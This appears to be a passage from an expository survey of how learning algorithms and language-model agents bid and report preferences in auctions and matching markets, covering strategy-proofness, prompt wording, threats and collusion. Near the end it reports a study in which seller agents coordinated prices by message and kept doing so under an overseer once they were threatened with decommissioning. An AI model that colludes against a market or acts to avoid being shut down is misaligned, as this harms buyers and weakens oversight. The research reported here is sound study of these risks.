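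People and models also tend to err in opposite directions. In the second-price experiments that Shah and colleagues use, 67% of human bids were above the bidder's value and 6% were below. Of the untruthful bids by models, 81% of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini's were too low, but about two thirds of Claude's were too high. Human mistakes in these auctions mostly raise the price a winner pays, while most of these models' mistakes lower it at the seller's expense, as stubborn buyers would.

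### Explanations that help and prompts that hurt

A marketplace that can't switch to a clock auction can still change the text that explains its rules. Zhu and colleagues tried about twenty ways of adding to or rewording that text in the sealed-bid auction, and a similar set in a school-choice market with four students and four schools.

The school market used *deferred acceptance*. Students submit rankings, and the procedure applies to schools on their behalf, starting with each student's first choice. Every school provisionally keeps the applicant with the highest priority and rejects the others, who go on to their next choice. A later applicant with higher priority can still displace the one the school kept. A student who is rejected by her first choice therefore has the same chance at her second as if she had listed it first, and she never gains by misreporting her ranking.

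| Added text | Auction: average size of error | School choice: pairs of schools in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| None | about $3.20 | 4.2% |
| Lays out the possible outcomes | $1.29 | 1.7% |
| States why the truth is safe | $1.95 | 0.2% |
| Asks the agent to plan one rejection ahead | not tested | 7.8% |
| Asks what the others will do | $3.93 | 5.1% |
| Asks what the others expect the agent to do | $3.87 | 9.1% |
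| Tells the agent to be risk-averse | $4.71 | 18.8% |

The safety message for the auction included the sentence "Your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay." The outcome description made the same point and explained what happens if the bid wins or loses. Both prompts improved bidding in all four models, but the improvements fall just short of significance at the usual 5% level after a correction for testing twenty prompts at once.

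More reasoning alone did not help. Prompting agents to consider the worst case for each bid raised the share of plans that did so from 2% to 43% but hardly changed the bids. Planning ahead in the school market made results worse, mostly for GPT-4o and Gemma. Zhu and colleagues suspect that planning gives a model material for strategising without showing it that strategy is pointless here. Prompts about other bidders' behaviour led agents to shade their bids further. But errors fell from $3.16 to $2.13 when agents were told that all bidders were rational and knew this of one another, and were asked whether there was a strategy they would all settle on.

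Role instructions could change bids substantially. Agents with a cautious persona underbid more, and a risk-seeking persona made Claude 3.5 Haiku overbid by $8.40 on average, even though risk attitudes give bidders no reason to bid untruthfully in this auction. In Project Deal, by contrast, instructions to bargain aggressively had little measurable effect on prices.

Zhu and colleagues also turned the school market into a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given school is the student's favourite among those left. This version is obviously strategy-proof for the school priorities they chose. GPT-4o and Gemini made no errors, Gemma made 3 in 210 decisions, and Claude made 16 in 194. These rates can't show whether the questions worked better than full rankings, because errors in the rankings were counted as misplaced pairs of schools, not as wrong answers.

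### Newer models and an old mistake

Zhu and colleagues chose their four main models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, because they still made enough errors to study. In an appendix, they also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the standard description, these newer models' bids differed from their true values by an average of three cents. As judged by a separate model, 45% of their written plans included an explanation of why truthful bidding is safe, compared with 2.7% for the older group.

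The models' accuracy depended on the wording, however. One version of the rules described the same auction but called the highest rival bid the bidder's "price to win", much like the menu descriptions discussed earlier. A person might find this version clearer. Claude Sonnet 5, which had bid exactly its value before, now missed it by $8.70 on average. In 145 plans, most of them under this wording, it derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction and bid accordingly. With three bidders, that equilibrium bid is two thirds of the value, which is about $8 too low for an average value of $24.50. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error also rose, from $0.12 to $2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected.

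These errors suggest that some capable models recognize a familiar auction and apply its textbook solution instead of working out the answer from the rules they are given. An operator who uses an unusual strategy-proof rule may therefore find that agents bid worse than they do in the standard auction.

### Free negotiation and matching mechanisms

A market can also replace bargaining with a central procedure. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared the two. Five agents on one side, such as job seekers, had to pair up with five on the other, such as companies. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. There were five sets of preferences and three cover stories (jobs, high schools and nurseries), with 100 trials for each combination.

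In free negotiation, agents exchanged messages and could apply, accept or refuse for up to 30 rounds. In one version the system paired them at random each round, and in the other the applicants chose whom to approach. Under the five central mechanisms, each applicant submitted a single ranking and the mechanism determined the matches.

Hoshino and colleagues call a result *stable* if no applicant and company would both prefer each other to the partners they got. They call it *efficient* if no other matching would make one applicant better off without making another worse off. Deferred acceptance produced stable results in at least 86% of trials in every setting, while negotiation with random pairing never exceeded 60%. When applicants could choose whom to approach, the rate stayed below 70% in most settings but reached 99% or 100% in three.

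The most efficient mechanism was *random serial dictatorship*, in which applicants take turns in a random order and each gets her favourite of the remaining places. At least 99% of its results were efficient in every setting, compared with at most 46% for negotiation with random pairing. Negotiation with free choice of partner was mostly below 70%, but it averaged 88% for one set of preferences, where it sometimes beat the more complicated mechanisms.

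These results favour central mechanisms but provide little evidence about stubbornness. No money changed hands, and every agent knew everyone's preferences, so no agent had a reservation value to hide. Free negotiation probably failed because ten agents struggled to coordinate within 30 rounds, not because some held out for better terms.

Hoshino and colleagues measured misreporting more directly by counting the applicants who submitted exactly their true ranking. Under random serial dictatorship, 99% to 100% did. Under deferred acceptance, an average of 95% did across the two sets of preferences comparable with an earlier experiment, in which about 55% of human subjects were truthful. Under a variant of deferred acceptance that improves applicants' results but is not strategy-proof, 87% of the agents and about 70% of people were truthful.

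Misreporting was common under the *Boston mechanism*, which is not strategy-proof, even among models that reported truthfully under strategy-proof rules. Under the Boston mechanism, a school's acceptances are final immediately, so a student who applies to a popular school first and is rejected may find her second choice already full. Agents that misreported often got a better partner than they would have had if everyone had been truthful.

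*Top trading cycles* is the exception. Each applicant points to her favourite company, and each company points to its highest-ranked applicant. When this forms a loop, every applicant in it gets the company she pointed to, and the process repeats with the rest. The rule is strategy-proof, but Gemini's truth-telling rate was mostly between 70% and 90%, lower than under the variant of deferred acceptance that rewards some lies. GPT-5.2 was truthful more often under top trading cycles than under that variant, but less often than under ordinary deferred acceptance. In some job-market settings, fewer than half of the results were efficient, because efficiency depends on truthful rankings.

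Lack of obviousness can't fully explain the exception, since deferred acceptance is not obviously strategy-proof in general either. Familiarity may matter, because deferred acceptance is among the best-known procedures in economics. Hoshino and colleagues did not name the mechanisms or mention dominant strategies in the prompts, but agents sometimes brought up both in their reasoning, presumably from training data. GPT-5.2 was also less truthful when the same problem was presented as a job market than as either of the two school markets.

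### Telling confusion from stubbornness

An agent that always bids $5 too low counts as tough by $5, whatever the reason. An operator deciding how to respond needs to know whether the low bid is a mistake or a strategy that has worked elsewhere.

In tests by Zhu and colleagues, 66% of GPT-4o's plans for first-price auctions called for bidding below its value, as did 68% of its second-price plans and 60% of its third-price plans. Its bids averaged between 82% and 88% of its value under all three rules. With three bidders, the equilibrium bids are two thirds of the value, the full value and twice the value, respectively. GPT-4o therefore bid too high in the first-price auction and too low in the other two. This pattern fits a habit of leaving a small profit margin better than a determination to hold out for more.

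Explaining what determines the price is another way to test why an agent underbids. If one sentence of explanation removes much of the underbidding, the agent was probably not underbidding for gain. By contrast, the buyer that Liu, Chen and colleagues trained to haggle made low offers because such offers had earned it more during training.

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) provide an example of confusion that cost the agent nothing. They ran 30 second-price auctions on each of two Llama models from Meta, with three bidders whose values were, for example, 40, 65 and 90. The bidder with the highest value won every auction under both models, so the allocation was always efficient. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid equaled its value in all 30 auctions, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B's did so in only one. The smaller model's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100 and averaged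 less than 1 below its value. It bid too high in some auctions and too low in others, which is consistent with confusion rather than stubbornness.

Against a rival that truthfully bids 65, every one of those bids wins at the same price, so the inaccurate model earns as much as the exact one. An operator who checked only who got the item would notice no difference, and selecting models by profit would favor neither. But the evidence is thin, since the two models came through a single provider and Albayaydh and Zhao had to rerun Llama 4 Scout after finding that their software had misread its bids.

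In the study by Zhu and colleagues, Gemma bid $5.30 too low on average. An agent that always bid this much too low would earn about 6% less than a truthful agent against two truthful rivals with values from the same range. At Claude's average error of $0.50, the loss would be less than 0.1%. Errors that vary around these averages cost more, but better models and clearer rules would probably remove small errors sooner than selection would.

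### No test of evolving dispositions

None of these studies let dispositions evolve. Agents did not multiply when they earned more or disappear when they earned less, and in the main experiments each auction or matching was independent of the others. Shah and colleagues also ran a repeated sealed-bid auction in which bidders saw earlier results, and found no meaningful learning. But that experiment tested whether agents adjust their own bids, and selection can happen without such adjustment, as Pilgrim and colleagues showed with their arithmetic agents.

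Bidders in the experiments were also not told their rivals' dispositions, so the results don't show whether they would give way to a rival they knew to be aggressive. The belief prompts give some reason for concern, because older models bid less when asked to think about their rivals, although their rivals' behaviour should have made no difference. The experiments did not test whether a newer model that correctly explains why truthful bidding is safe would keep bidding its value against a rival known to bid 100 every time. Understanding the rule would not be enough to predict its bid, because its value and a lower bid might both be best replies.

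A direct test would apply the copying procedure of Pilgrim and colleagues to two populations of agents. Agents in the first would haggle or bid in a double auction, and agents in the second would bid in a second-price auction. In both, each agent's standing instructions would be visible to the other side. If the theory is right, toughness should spread in the first population but gain no advantage in the second as long as rivals keep bidding truthfully.

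## When users misinform their own bidding agents

A strategy-proof auction gives an agent no reason to misreport the value it works with. But that value comes from the agent's user, who may have entered a false one. If every agent simply bid the number its user gave it, lying to the agent would be the same as lying to the auctioneer, which provably gains nothing in a second-price auction. The two are no longer the same when agents learn from experience, because what one agent bids affects how its rivals bid later.

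### The game between users

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) describes this situation as a game between the users. Each user enters a number into her own agent, such as what an item is worth to her or what it costs her to make. The agents then interact over many rounds, each treating its user's number as true. The user's payoff is her average gain per round, calculated from her true number. The game is *manipulation-free* if no user can gain by entering a false number while the others enter true ones.

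Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 1 minus their combined output. Each has a cost of 1/2 per unit and lets a learning agent decide how much to produce. If both firms tell their agents the truth, each agent settles on an output of 1/6, and each firm earns 1/36, or 0.028. If one firm tells its agent that the cost is only 3/8, that agent raises its output to 1/4, the rival's agent cuts its output to 1/8, and the first firm's true profit rises to 1/32, or 0.031. The rival has the same incentive to lie. In equilibrium both firms claim a cost of 2/5, and each earns only 1/50, or 0.020.

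The double auction with tough bargainers had the same structure, but here the commitment that influences the rival comes from the user's instruction. Neither agent has an unusual disposition, and each does its best with the number it was given.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a user who has a dominant strategy may still gain by misinforming her own agent. She gains whenever she would do better by committing to some other move and letting the other side respond to it, provided she can choose from a wide enough range of numbers to enter.

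### What a regret-minimizing agent learns

The agents in these models *minimize regret*. Let bₜ be the agent's bid in auction t, mₜ the highest rival bid, and u(b, m) what a bid of b earns against m. After T auctions, the agent's regret is

R = max over b of Σ u(b, mₜ) − Σ u(bₜ, mₜ)

An agent's regret R over T auctions is what the best single bid, repeated every time, would have earned against the same rival bids, minus what the agent earned. If an agent earned 80 over 1,000 auctions and a constant bid of 45 would have earned 100, its regret is 20, or 0.02 per auction. An agent minimizes regret if R/T shrinks towards zero as T grows.

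*Multiplicative weights* is a standard way to achieve low regret. The agent starts with the same weight on every allowed bid. After each auction, it works out what each bid would have earned and raises the weights of the better ones. It then picks its next bid at random, choosing each bid with probability proportional to its weight. Kolumbus and Nisan cite studies of large advertising datasets in which real bids were mostly consistent with low regret.

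In a second-price auction, truthful bidding never produces regret. Other bids may also produce none, in which case the agent has no reason from experience to prefer bidding truthfully.

### Why the loser keeps bidding low

In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) simulated two multiplicative-weights agents competing in repeated second-price auctions. The item was always worth 1 to one user and 0.5 to the other, and no agent could bid above the value its user had reported. If both agents had bid truthfully, the winner would have paid 0.5. In the simulation, the user with the higher value won almost every auction and paid about 0.27 on average.

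At first both agents bid almost at random, and the lower-value agent sometimes wins. The higher-value agent soon learns to bid above 0.5, because a lower bid sometimes loses an auction worth winning. From then on, the lower-value agent loses whatever it bids. Bids of 0.10 and 0.50 both earn nothing, so neither gains weight on the other, and the agent's bids stay scattered between 0 and 0.5. An even scatter would average 0.25. The price is slightly higher because the few early wins tilted the weights towards higher bids.

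Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this happens for any two different values. The stronger agent bids at or below the weaker one's value only a limited number of times, so the weaker agent has only a limited number of rounds to learn from, however long the series lasts. The same difficulty arose in the ultimatum game, where selection against a bad strategy disappeared along with the cases in which that strategy reduced payoffs.

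A user can exploit this by overstating her value to her own agent. Suppose the item is worth 0.4 to her and 0.5 to her rival. If she tells her agent the truth, it ends up losing every auction. If she claims a value of 1, the agents behave exactly as in the simulation, and hers always wins even though her rival values the item more. She pays 0.27 on average, so her average gain is 0.13 per auction.

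Larger exaggerations work better. An agent given a very high value for the item rarely bids in the rival's range, even at the start, so the rival's agent learns even less. This resembles the earlier case of the aggressive bidder whose rivals give up, except that here nobody has to recognise the bidder.

Exaggerating can lose a user money if the rival exaggerates too, because the winner pays, on average, at least half of what the losing user reported. If the rival also claims a value of nearly 1, a user with a true value of 0.4 who outbids him pays about 0.5 or more and so loses about 0.1 or more per auction. In the equilibria that Kolumbus and Nisan find, therefore, one user exaggerates as much as possible and the other reports a moderate value and loses.

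The model probably overstates the problem for real markets. Its two users compete for the same item every time, and their values for it never change. If the values varied, the weaker agent would keep encountering auctions it could win. Kolumbus and Nisan expect the revenue loss to be smaller with many advertisers, though they doubt that it is negligible. They also point to earlier work in which all agents first bid at random for a long time and learn enough from doing so to settle on truthful bidding.

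### Why a first-price auction can restore the truth

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so its agent has a reason to bid less. Suppose the values are again 1 and 0.5, and the weaker agent mostly bids around 0.25. The stronger agent learns that bidding just above 0.25 earns more than bidding 0.6. But then the weaker agent learns that a slightly higher bid would have won at a profit, so it raises its bid. This feedback, which stopped in the second-price auction, continues until the price reaches about 0.5.

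The user who reports the higher value therefore wins and pays roughly the lower reported value. For the users, this is a second-price auction, so their best strategy is to tell their agents the truth. The table shows the average gain of the user with a value of 0.4 when the rival truthfully reports 0.5.

| Auction between learning agents | She reports 0.4 | She reports 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 0 | wins at about 0.27: gain of 0.13 |
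| First-price | 0 | wins at about 0.50: loss of 0.10 |

The agent bids below the user's true value, so the user doesn't have to report a lower value to it. Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for two *mean-based* agents, which rarely choose a bid that would have done clearly worse than another in past auctions. Their proof also requires the pattern of bids to settle down, but they conjecture that multiplicative-weights agents don't need this condition.

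Low regret alone would not be enough. Suppose both users value the item at 1. Their agents always submit identical bids, which are equally often 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73, and a coin toss decides who wins. Each agent earns 0.271 on average, and no constant bid would have earned more than about 0.27, so neither has any regret. Yet the average price is 0.46 instead of 1.

The result also does not hold in every auction where winners pay their own bids. Kolumbus and Nisan studied such an auction for two advertising slots, one of which gets half as many clicks as the other. When a click is worth 1 to both users, one user does best by exaggerating as much as possible and the other by reporting only about 0.54. The seller's share of the total value drops from 31% under truthful reports to 11%. The formulas behind these figures closely match the simulations, but Kolumbus and Nisan have not fully proved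 them.

### Advertisers who misstate their targets

Online advertisers often give their agents a goal instead of a value. An advertiser might ask for as many sign-ups as possible at an average cost of no more than 60 cents each, or for as much as a fixed budget will buy. Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, ask whether an advertiser who wants to win as much as possible within her true limit can gain by stating a different target or budget.

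In an example adapted from theirs, two advertisers compete for three ad spaces in second-price auctions. The spaces would bring them these numbers of sign-ups:

| | Space A | Space B | Space C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser 1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Advertiser 2 | 10 | 13 | 100 |

Advertiser 1's true limit is 60 cents per sign-up, and advertiser 2's is 70 cents. Each agent chooses one amount per sign-up and bids it on every space. That amount can exceed the limit because the agent pays the rival's bid, and the limit applies only to the agent's average cost.

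Suppose advertiser 1 states her true limit. The agents may settle on bids of $1.00 per sign-up for her and $2.38 for the rival. She then wins only space A, which gives her 40 sign-ups for $23.80, or 59.5 cents each. Adding space B would raise her average cost to 78 cents. The rival wins B and C for $50, and adding A would raise its average cost to 73 cents. Neither agent can win more within its limit, so both keep their bids.

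The agents could also have settled on $1.60 for her and $1.20 for the rival. She would then win A and B, which bring 70 sign-ups at 39 cents each. Telling the truth does not determine which of these outcomes she gets.

If she states a limit of 40 cents, her agent can no longer pay 59.5 cents for the sign-ups from space A. In the model of Alimohammadi and colleagues, this rules out the worse outcome and leaves only the one with 70 sign-ups. Her instruction is a form of stubbornness because it understates what a sign-up is worth to her.

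Budgets can also give users a reason to misinform their own agents. In another of the paper's examples, an advertiser with a budget of 20 might win only two of four ad spaces if she states her budget truthfully, but is sure to win three if she claims a budget of 10.

Changing the auction does not solve the problem here. Alimohammadi and colleagues find that first-price and second-price auctions lead to the same outcomes when there are very many small ad spaces. Both can reward misreporting, as can any strategy-proof auction that always sells the space, treats bidders alike and allocates the space the same way when all bids are multiplied by the same number. This is consistent with strategy-proofness, which protects a bidder who maximizes profit on each item, because these agents instead maximize the number of sign-ups under a limit that ties all the items together.

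Advertisers have little temptation to misinform their agents when they value the same spaces highly, so that competition is intense everywhere. The temptation disappears in first-price auctions if every agent must bid the same multiple of its value on each space. Raising a target can then only raise prices, which never helps rivals, so only the advertiser who raised it can win more. But uniform bids aren't optimal in a first-price auction, and an advertiser might get around the restriction by splitting one campaign into several with different targets.

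### Comparing like with like

Alimohammadi and colleagues require the worst result of telling the truth to be at least as good as the best result of any misreport, according to Liaw and Zhu (2025) in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*. This standard is so demanding that a report that could bring either 40 or 70 sign-ups would fail even when compared with itself, because its worst result is lower than its best.

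Liaw and Zhu compare the worst result of understating a cost target with the worst result of reporting it truthfully, as a cautious advertiser would, and the best with the best, as an optimist would. By either measure, an advertiser never gains from understating its target in a second-price auction. The proof, which does not cover budgets, holds for any number of advertisers if their agents can bid freely on each space, and for two advertisers if each agent has to bid uniformly.

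The two papers also differ over how low an agent may bid. The example above requires both agents to bid at least $1.00 per sign-up. Liaw and Zhu require only that an agent bid at least its stated limit. With a stated limit of 40 cents, advertiser 1's agent could bid 40 cents while the rival's bids $1.70. The rival wins all three spaces, and even space A would cost advertiser 1 42.5 cents per sign-up, so her agent stays out. She can also end up with nothing if she reports truthfully and the rival's agent bids $2.41 per sign-up. Her worst result is therefore zero and her best is 70 under either report.

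In this example, the false report and the truthful one do equally well by both measures. An advertiser who knows from experience where the agents usually settle may still prefer one of them. Selection would also depend on where the agents usually settle, because it acts on the results that occur, not on the best and worst possible results.

### Agents that are safe to tell the truth

A developer can also address the problem through the choice of the agent's learning method. *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (Kumar, Schneider and Sivan, 2024) starts from a result of Braverman and colleagues (2018) that mean-based agents can be manipulated by both buyers and sellers. A buyer can gain by misreporting her values to such an agent, and a seller who knows how the agent works can earn more revenue by setting a high minimum price and lowering it step by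 step.

This seems to contradict the finding that first-price auctions make it safe to tell a mean-based agent the truth, but the settings differ. In the auctions that Kolumbus and Nisan studied, each user's value stayed the same and two learning agents settled into a stable pattern. Kumar and colleagues let the buyer's value vary from one auction to the next and let the competing bids follow any pattern.

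Their agent uses *gradient ascent*, repeatedly taking a small step in whatever direction would have improved its last result. For each possible bid, it tracks how likely it is to bid at least that much. Suppose the lowest winning bid in the last auction was 30 cents. The agent becomes more likely to bid at least 30 cents, because that would have won, and less likely to bid 31 cents or more, because the extra would have been wasted. It doesn't change the likelihoods for amounts below 30 cents. Then it makes the smallest correction that turns the new numbers into a valid bidding rule.

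Gradient ascent makes that correction after every auction, while a closely related mean-based method adds up all its past steps and corrects only the total. If one bid has done well for a long time, that total can go far beyond the valid range and take a long time to return when conditions change. Because gradient ascent discards the excess each time, past auctions affect it less and a manipulator has less to exploit.

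Kumar and colleagues prove that a buyer who misreports her values to her bidding agent gains at most an amount proportional to √T over T auctions. For illustration, if values lie between 0 and 1 and the constant is 1, she can gain at most 100 over 10,000 auctions, or 0.01 per auction. Over a million auctions, the limit falls to 0.001 per auction. The version of the algorithm with this property works without advance information about how the buyer's values vary. It also limits the seller's average revenue to roughly what the best fixed minimum price would earn.

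Kumar and colleagues claim that when all buyers learn at the same time, none of them would prefer *in hindsight* to have misreported. "In hindsight" most naturally means with the competing bids held fixed. In the second-price simulation, though, the exaggerating user gained because her agent's behaviour changed what the rival's agent learned, and a guarantee that takes rival bids as given does not cover such a gain.

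### Selection acts on the user and the agent together

In all these models, the user's payoff depends on both the agent's method and the number the user enters, so selection acts on the two together. A user who exaggerates to an honest learning agent can earn more than one who tells the same agent the truth. If other users copy the exaggerator's setting, exaggeration spreads even though the software never changes.

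An operator who inspected only the agents would miss this misreport. The agent that buys at 0.27 was told that its user values the item at 1, when the true value is 0.4, and it passes any test of whether it serves the value it was given. To find the misreport, the operator would have to know the user's true value, which the auction was supposed to reveal.

Exaggerating should pay best when few users do it, because it can lose money against a rival who also exaggerates. If users imitate one another, some could therefore end up exaggerating while others stay truthful. This is an inference from the users' payoffs, since Kolumbus and Nisan did not model how instructions spread.

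A user would still be tempted to misreport her value if she replaced her learning agent with one that simply bids the value she reports. Suppose the item is worth 0.4 to her, but she reports 1, so her agent bids 1 every time against a learning agent whose user values the item at 0.5. The learning agent never wins, so its bids stay evenly scattered between 0 and 0.5. On average, she pays 0.25 and gains 0.15. The second-price guarantee holds in full only when rivals' agents do not adapt to what they have seen.

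Language models may be less exposed to this problem than the algorithms studied here. Shah and colleagues found no meaningful learning when their models bid in a repeated auction, and an agent that doesn't learn from its losses can't learn to bid low. But the problem could return if a developer gives a model memory of past auctions or trains it on its own bidding record.

Besides giving their agents values and targets, users can let them pay rival agents during a series of auctions. Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) show in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* that users have an incentive to do so. In a second-price auction, these payments can leave the seller with almost no revenue.

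## Threats, collusion and exit outside the rules

Payments between rival agents can deprive a second-price auction of revenue without contradicting the proof that truthful bidding is best. The proof covers only one bidder's choice of bid in a single auction, with everyone else's bids held fixed. It does not cover threats about later auctions, deals between bidders, agents that enter under two names, operators who invent bids, or traders who leave for another market. All of these problems have remedies, but each remedy has a drawback.

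### Threatening a rival who won't give way

Suppose two agents compete in a series of second-price auctions. Each item is worth 60 to the first agent's principal and 80 to the second's. If both bid truthfully, the second agent always wins, pays 60 and gains 20. Now suppose the first agent announces that it wants every other item. If the second agent bids zero in those auctions, the first will bid its true value of 60 in the rest. If the second agent refuses, the first will bid 79 every time.

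A rival gains 1 per auction if it refuses and 10 on average if it yields, because yielding lets it gain 20 in half the auctions. The threatening agent gets the items in the other half for free and gains 30 per auction on average, whereas truthful bidding would have earned it nothing. Each auction is still strategy-proof, since a rival that bids zero gives up a gain of 20 in that auction. The rival accepts this loss because it changes the bids it will face later.

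An agent making this threat is in a stronger position than the aggressive bidder described earlier, because its rivals gain by giving way, rather than merely losing nothing. Selection therefore favours giving way wherever such threats are common. Carrying out the threat also costs the agent nothing if it knows its rival's value, because its bid of 79 loses to the rival's bid of 80. But if the rival's value has dropped to 70, the agent wins and pays 70 for something worth 60 to it.

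An agent that can bind itself in advance, and prove it, can cooperate without a series of auctions. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a divorcing couple who can each hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. Even if the dispute is a prisoner's dilemma, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, so the couple can settle amicably in a single encounter.

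The same device can also support much less friendly outcomes. For any two-player game with finitely many moves, Kalai and colleagues construct a set of conditional commitments that can sustain, in equilibrium, any outcome that gives each player at least as much as that player could secure against an opponent trying only to punish it. Each player submits a joint plan and a secret random number. If the plans match, the two numbers together determine the moves, and neither player can bias the result. If the plans differ, each player punishes the other.

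In a second-price auction, a hostile rival can always bid above an agent's value, so the agent can guarantee itself only a payoff of zero. The theorem therefore allows almost any division between the two bidders and does not predict which will happen. The agent with a value of 60 might get every item free, or every second item, or none. Players may decline to commit, but that doesn't protect them, because the other side can commit to punishing them for it.

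*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) had already shown how software could make such commitments. Each player submits a program that can read the other's text. One such program cooperates if the two texts are identical and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, neither can gain by switching to another program. Comparing texts is fragile, though, because a harmless difference in wording would trigger defection. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies programs that instead run their opponents' programs, and so respond the same way to any two that behave alike.

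Bidders in a real auction don't know each other's values, although Kalai and colleagues assume they do. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the result to players with private information, but only for outcomes that also give them no reason to misrepresent it. Language models can follow the simpler kind of conditional strategy. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), the prompt told two agents to signal with low bids, match a rival's low bids and punish exploitation with a high bid in the next round. Over runs of ten rounds, the agents lowered their bids until they reached the outcome with the highest joint payoff. The experiment used a different bidding game, and the agents had explicit instructions, so it does not show that models would invent such threats in a second-price auction.

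A market operator can weaken threats by hiding who is bidding and keeping agents' instructions private, because a threat works only if the rival knows whom it comes from and believes it. Even without these measures, an agent would find it hard to prove that it will carry out a threat. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that owners can change code after others have inspected it. But agents that meet often can build a reputation for carrying out threats, which makes their threats believable without other proof.

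A market that hides agents' instructions from each other to stop threats also prevents useful commitments. Two tough bargainers in a double auction would both earn more if neither were tough. If they could read each other's instructions, each could promise to stop being tough as long as the other did too.

### Bidders who collude

Two bidders can do even better by agreeing in advance. If they value an item at 80 and 60 and bid truthfully in a second-price auction, the winner gains 20, the loser gains nothing and the seller receives 60. If the loser bids zero instead, the winner pays nothing and gains 80. The winner can then pay the loser 30, which leaves them with gains of 50 and 30 and the seller with nothing.

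In a second-price auction, a high bid doesn't raise the bidder's own price, which makes truthful bidding safe but also makes this agreement easy to keep. The winner still bids 80, so a partner who broke the deal by bidding 60 would lose anyway. In a first-price auction, the winner has to bid low to save money. If it bids 1, its partner can bid 2 and get an item worth 60, for a gain of 58 instead of the promised 30.

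Bidders who can't pay each other can take turns winning. According to Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, the theory of repeated auctions suggests that taking turns should be easier to sustain in second-price auctions than in first-price ones when bidders see only who won. Their simulations, however, produced low bids only in first-price auctions. They ran two simple learning agents, both with a value of 1, through a million auctions and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. The agents ended up bidding competitively in second-price auctions, but their average bid in first-price auctions was 0.24.

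The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each possible bid earns, now and later. They did not remember past auctions in a way that would let them punish each other. Bids fell because the winner of a first-price auction learns to win by as little as possible, so after experimenting, the two agents tend to return to the same low bid. A second-price winner has no such reason to lower its bid. When Banchio and Skrzypacz told the agents the lowest bid that would have won, first-price bidding became competitive too.

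Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations seem to show the opposite, with low prices in second-price auctions, but their users had different valuations, so the weaker agent lost constantly and stopped learning. Their agents also knew what every bid would have earned, information that restored competition in Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auctions. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) warns against basing market design on the Q-learning result, because bidding software on the main advertising platforms has a different task, spreading a budget over many auctions.

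Language models can also coordinate in words. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) ran markets with five buyers and five sellers over 30 rounds. Each unit was worth $100 to a buyer and $80 to a seller, and matched pairs traded at the midpoint of their bid and ask. The table shows averages for sellers based on GPT-4.1.

| Condition | Trade price | Sellers' total profit |
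|---|---|---|
| Sellers cannot message each other | $87.71 | $613 |
| Sellers can message each other | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, with an overseer reading them | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with a warning from the CEO about margins | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, with both overseer and warning | $96.16 | $450 |

The sellers coordinated more when they could send messages, but they didn't profit from it. At these average prices, their profits imply that they made roughly 80 of 150 possible sales without messages and 43 with them. Being stubborn as a group lost them sales, as it does for a single seller. The estimates are imprecise, since each of the first two rows rests on ten sessions and their uncertainty ranges overlap.

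The CEO warned the agents that they would be decommissioned if they failed to maintain healthy margins. This warning pushed prices up even when the sellers knew that an overseer was reading their messages and that they could lose their licences for colluding. A market operator can supply an overseer but doesn't control the instructions that users write for their agents. Because the market was not strategy-proof and the models date from early 2025, the experiment is better evidence of the agents' willingness to coordinate than of how a second-price auction would work with today's models.

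More recent work examines whether collusion depends on agents being alike, mostly in markets where sellers set prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that collusion weakens when agents differ in how patient they are. Differences in model size do little to weaken collusion and can even help it, because the larger model sets a high price and the smaller one follows. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) concludes that the tendency to collude is a property of the particular model. Mixing models did not in itself reduce collusion, and only markets in which every firm used a different model were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

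Bidders can reduce a seller's revenue without communicating. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) reports that a seller can earn less from two bidders built on the same model than from two independent ones, even though ordinary checks of price levels would show nothing wrong. For example, suppose each of two bidders is equally likely to bid 40 or 60. In a first-price auction, the seller receives 55 on average if the bids are independent, but only 50 if the bidders always bid alike. Each bidder's own record looks the same in both cases, so checking the bidders separately would not reveal the difference.

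The effect depends on the auction format. In a second-price auction with the same bids, the average price is 45 if the bids are independent and 50 if they always match, so the seller gains from similarity. If one bidder bids high whenever the other bids low, as they would when taking turns, the price is always 40 and the seller loses. An operator therefore has to examine how bids move together as well as how high they are.

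A reserve price limits how much colluding bidders can save. With a reserve of 50, the bidders with values of 80 and 60 save 10 between them instead of 60, but the item goes unsold whenever nobody values it at 50 or more. The operator can also keep the winner's identity secret, which makes it harder for colluding bidders to check that everyone is keeping the agreement. However, publishing less also makes it harder for bidders to check the operator.

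### One bidder under two names

An agent can sometimes collude with itself by opening a second account, which is easy for software to do. Strategy-proofness only rules out gains from a false report under one name. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara showed in 2004 that *false-name bids* can be profitable in a VCG auction for several goods, where each winner pays the loss that its presence causes the others.

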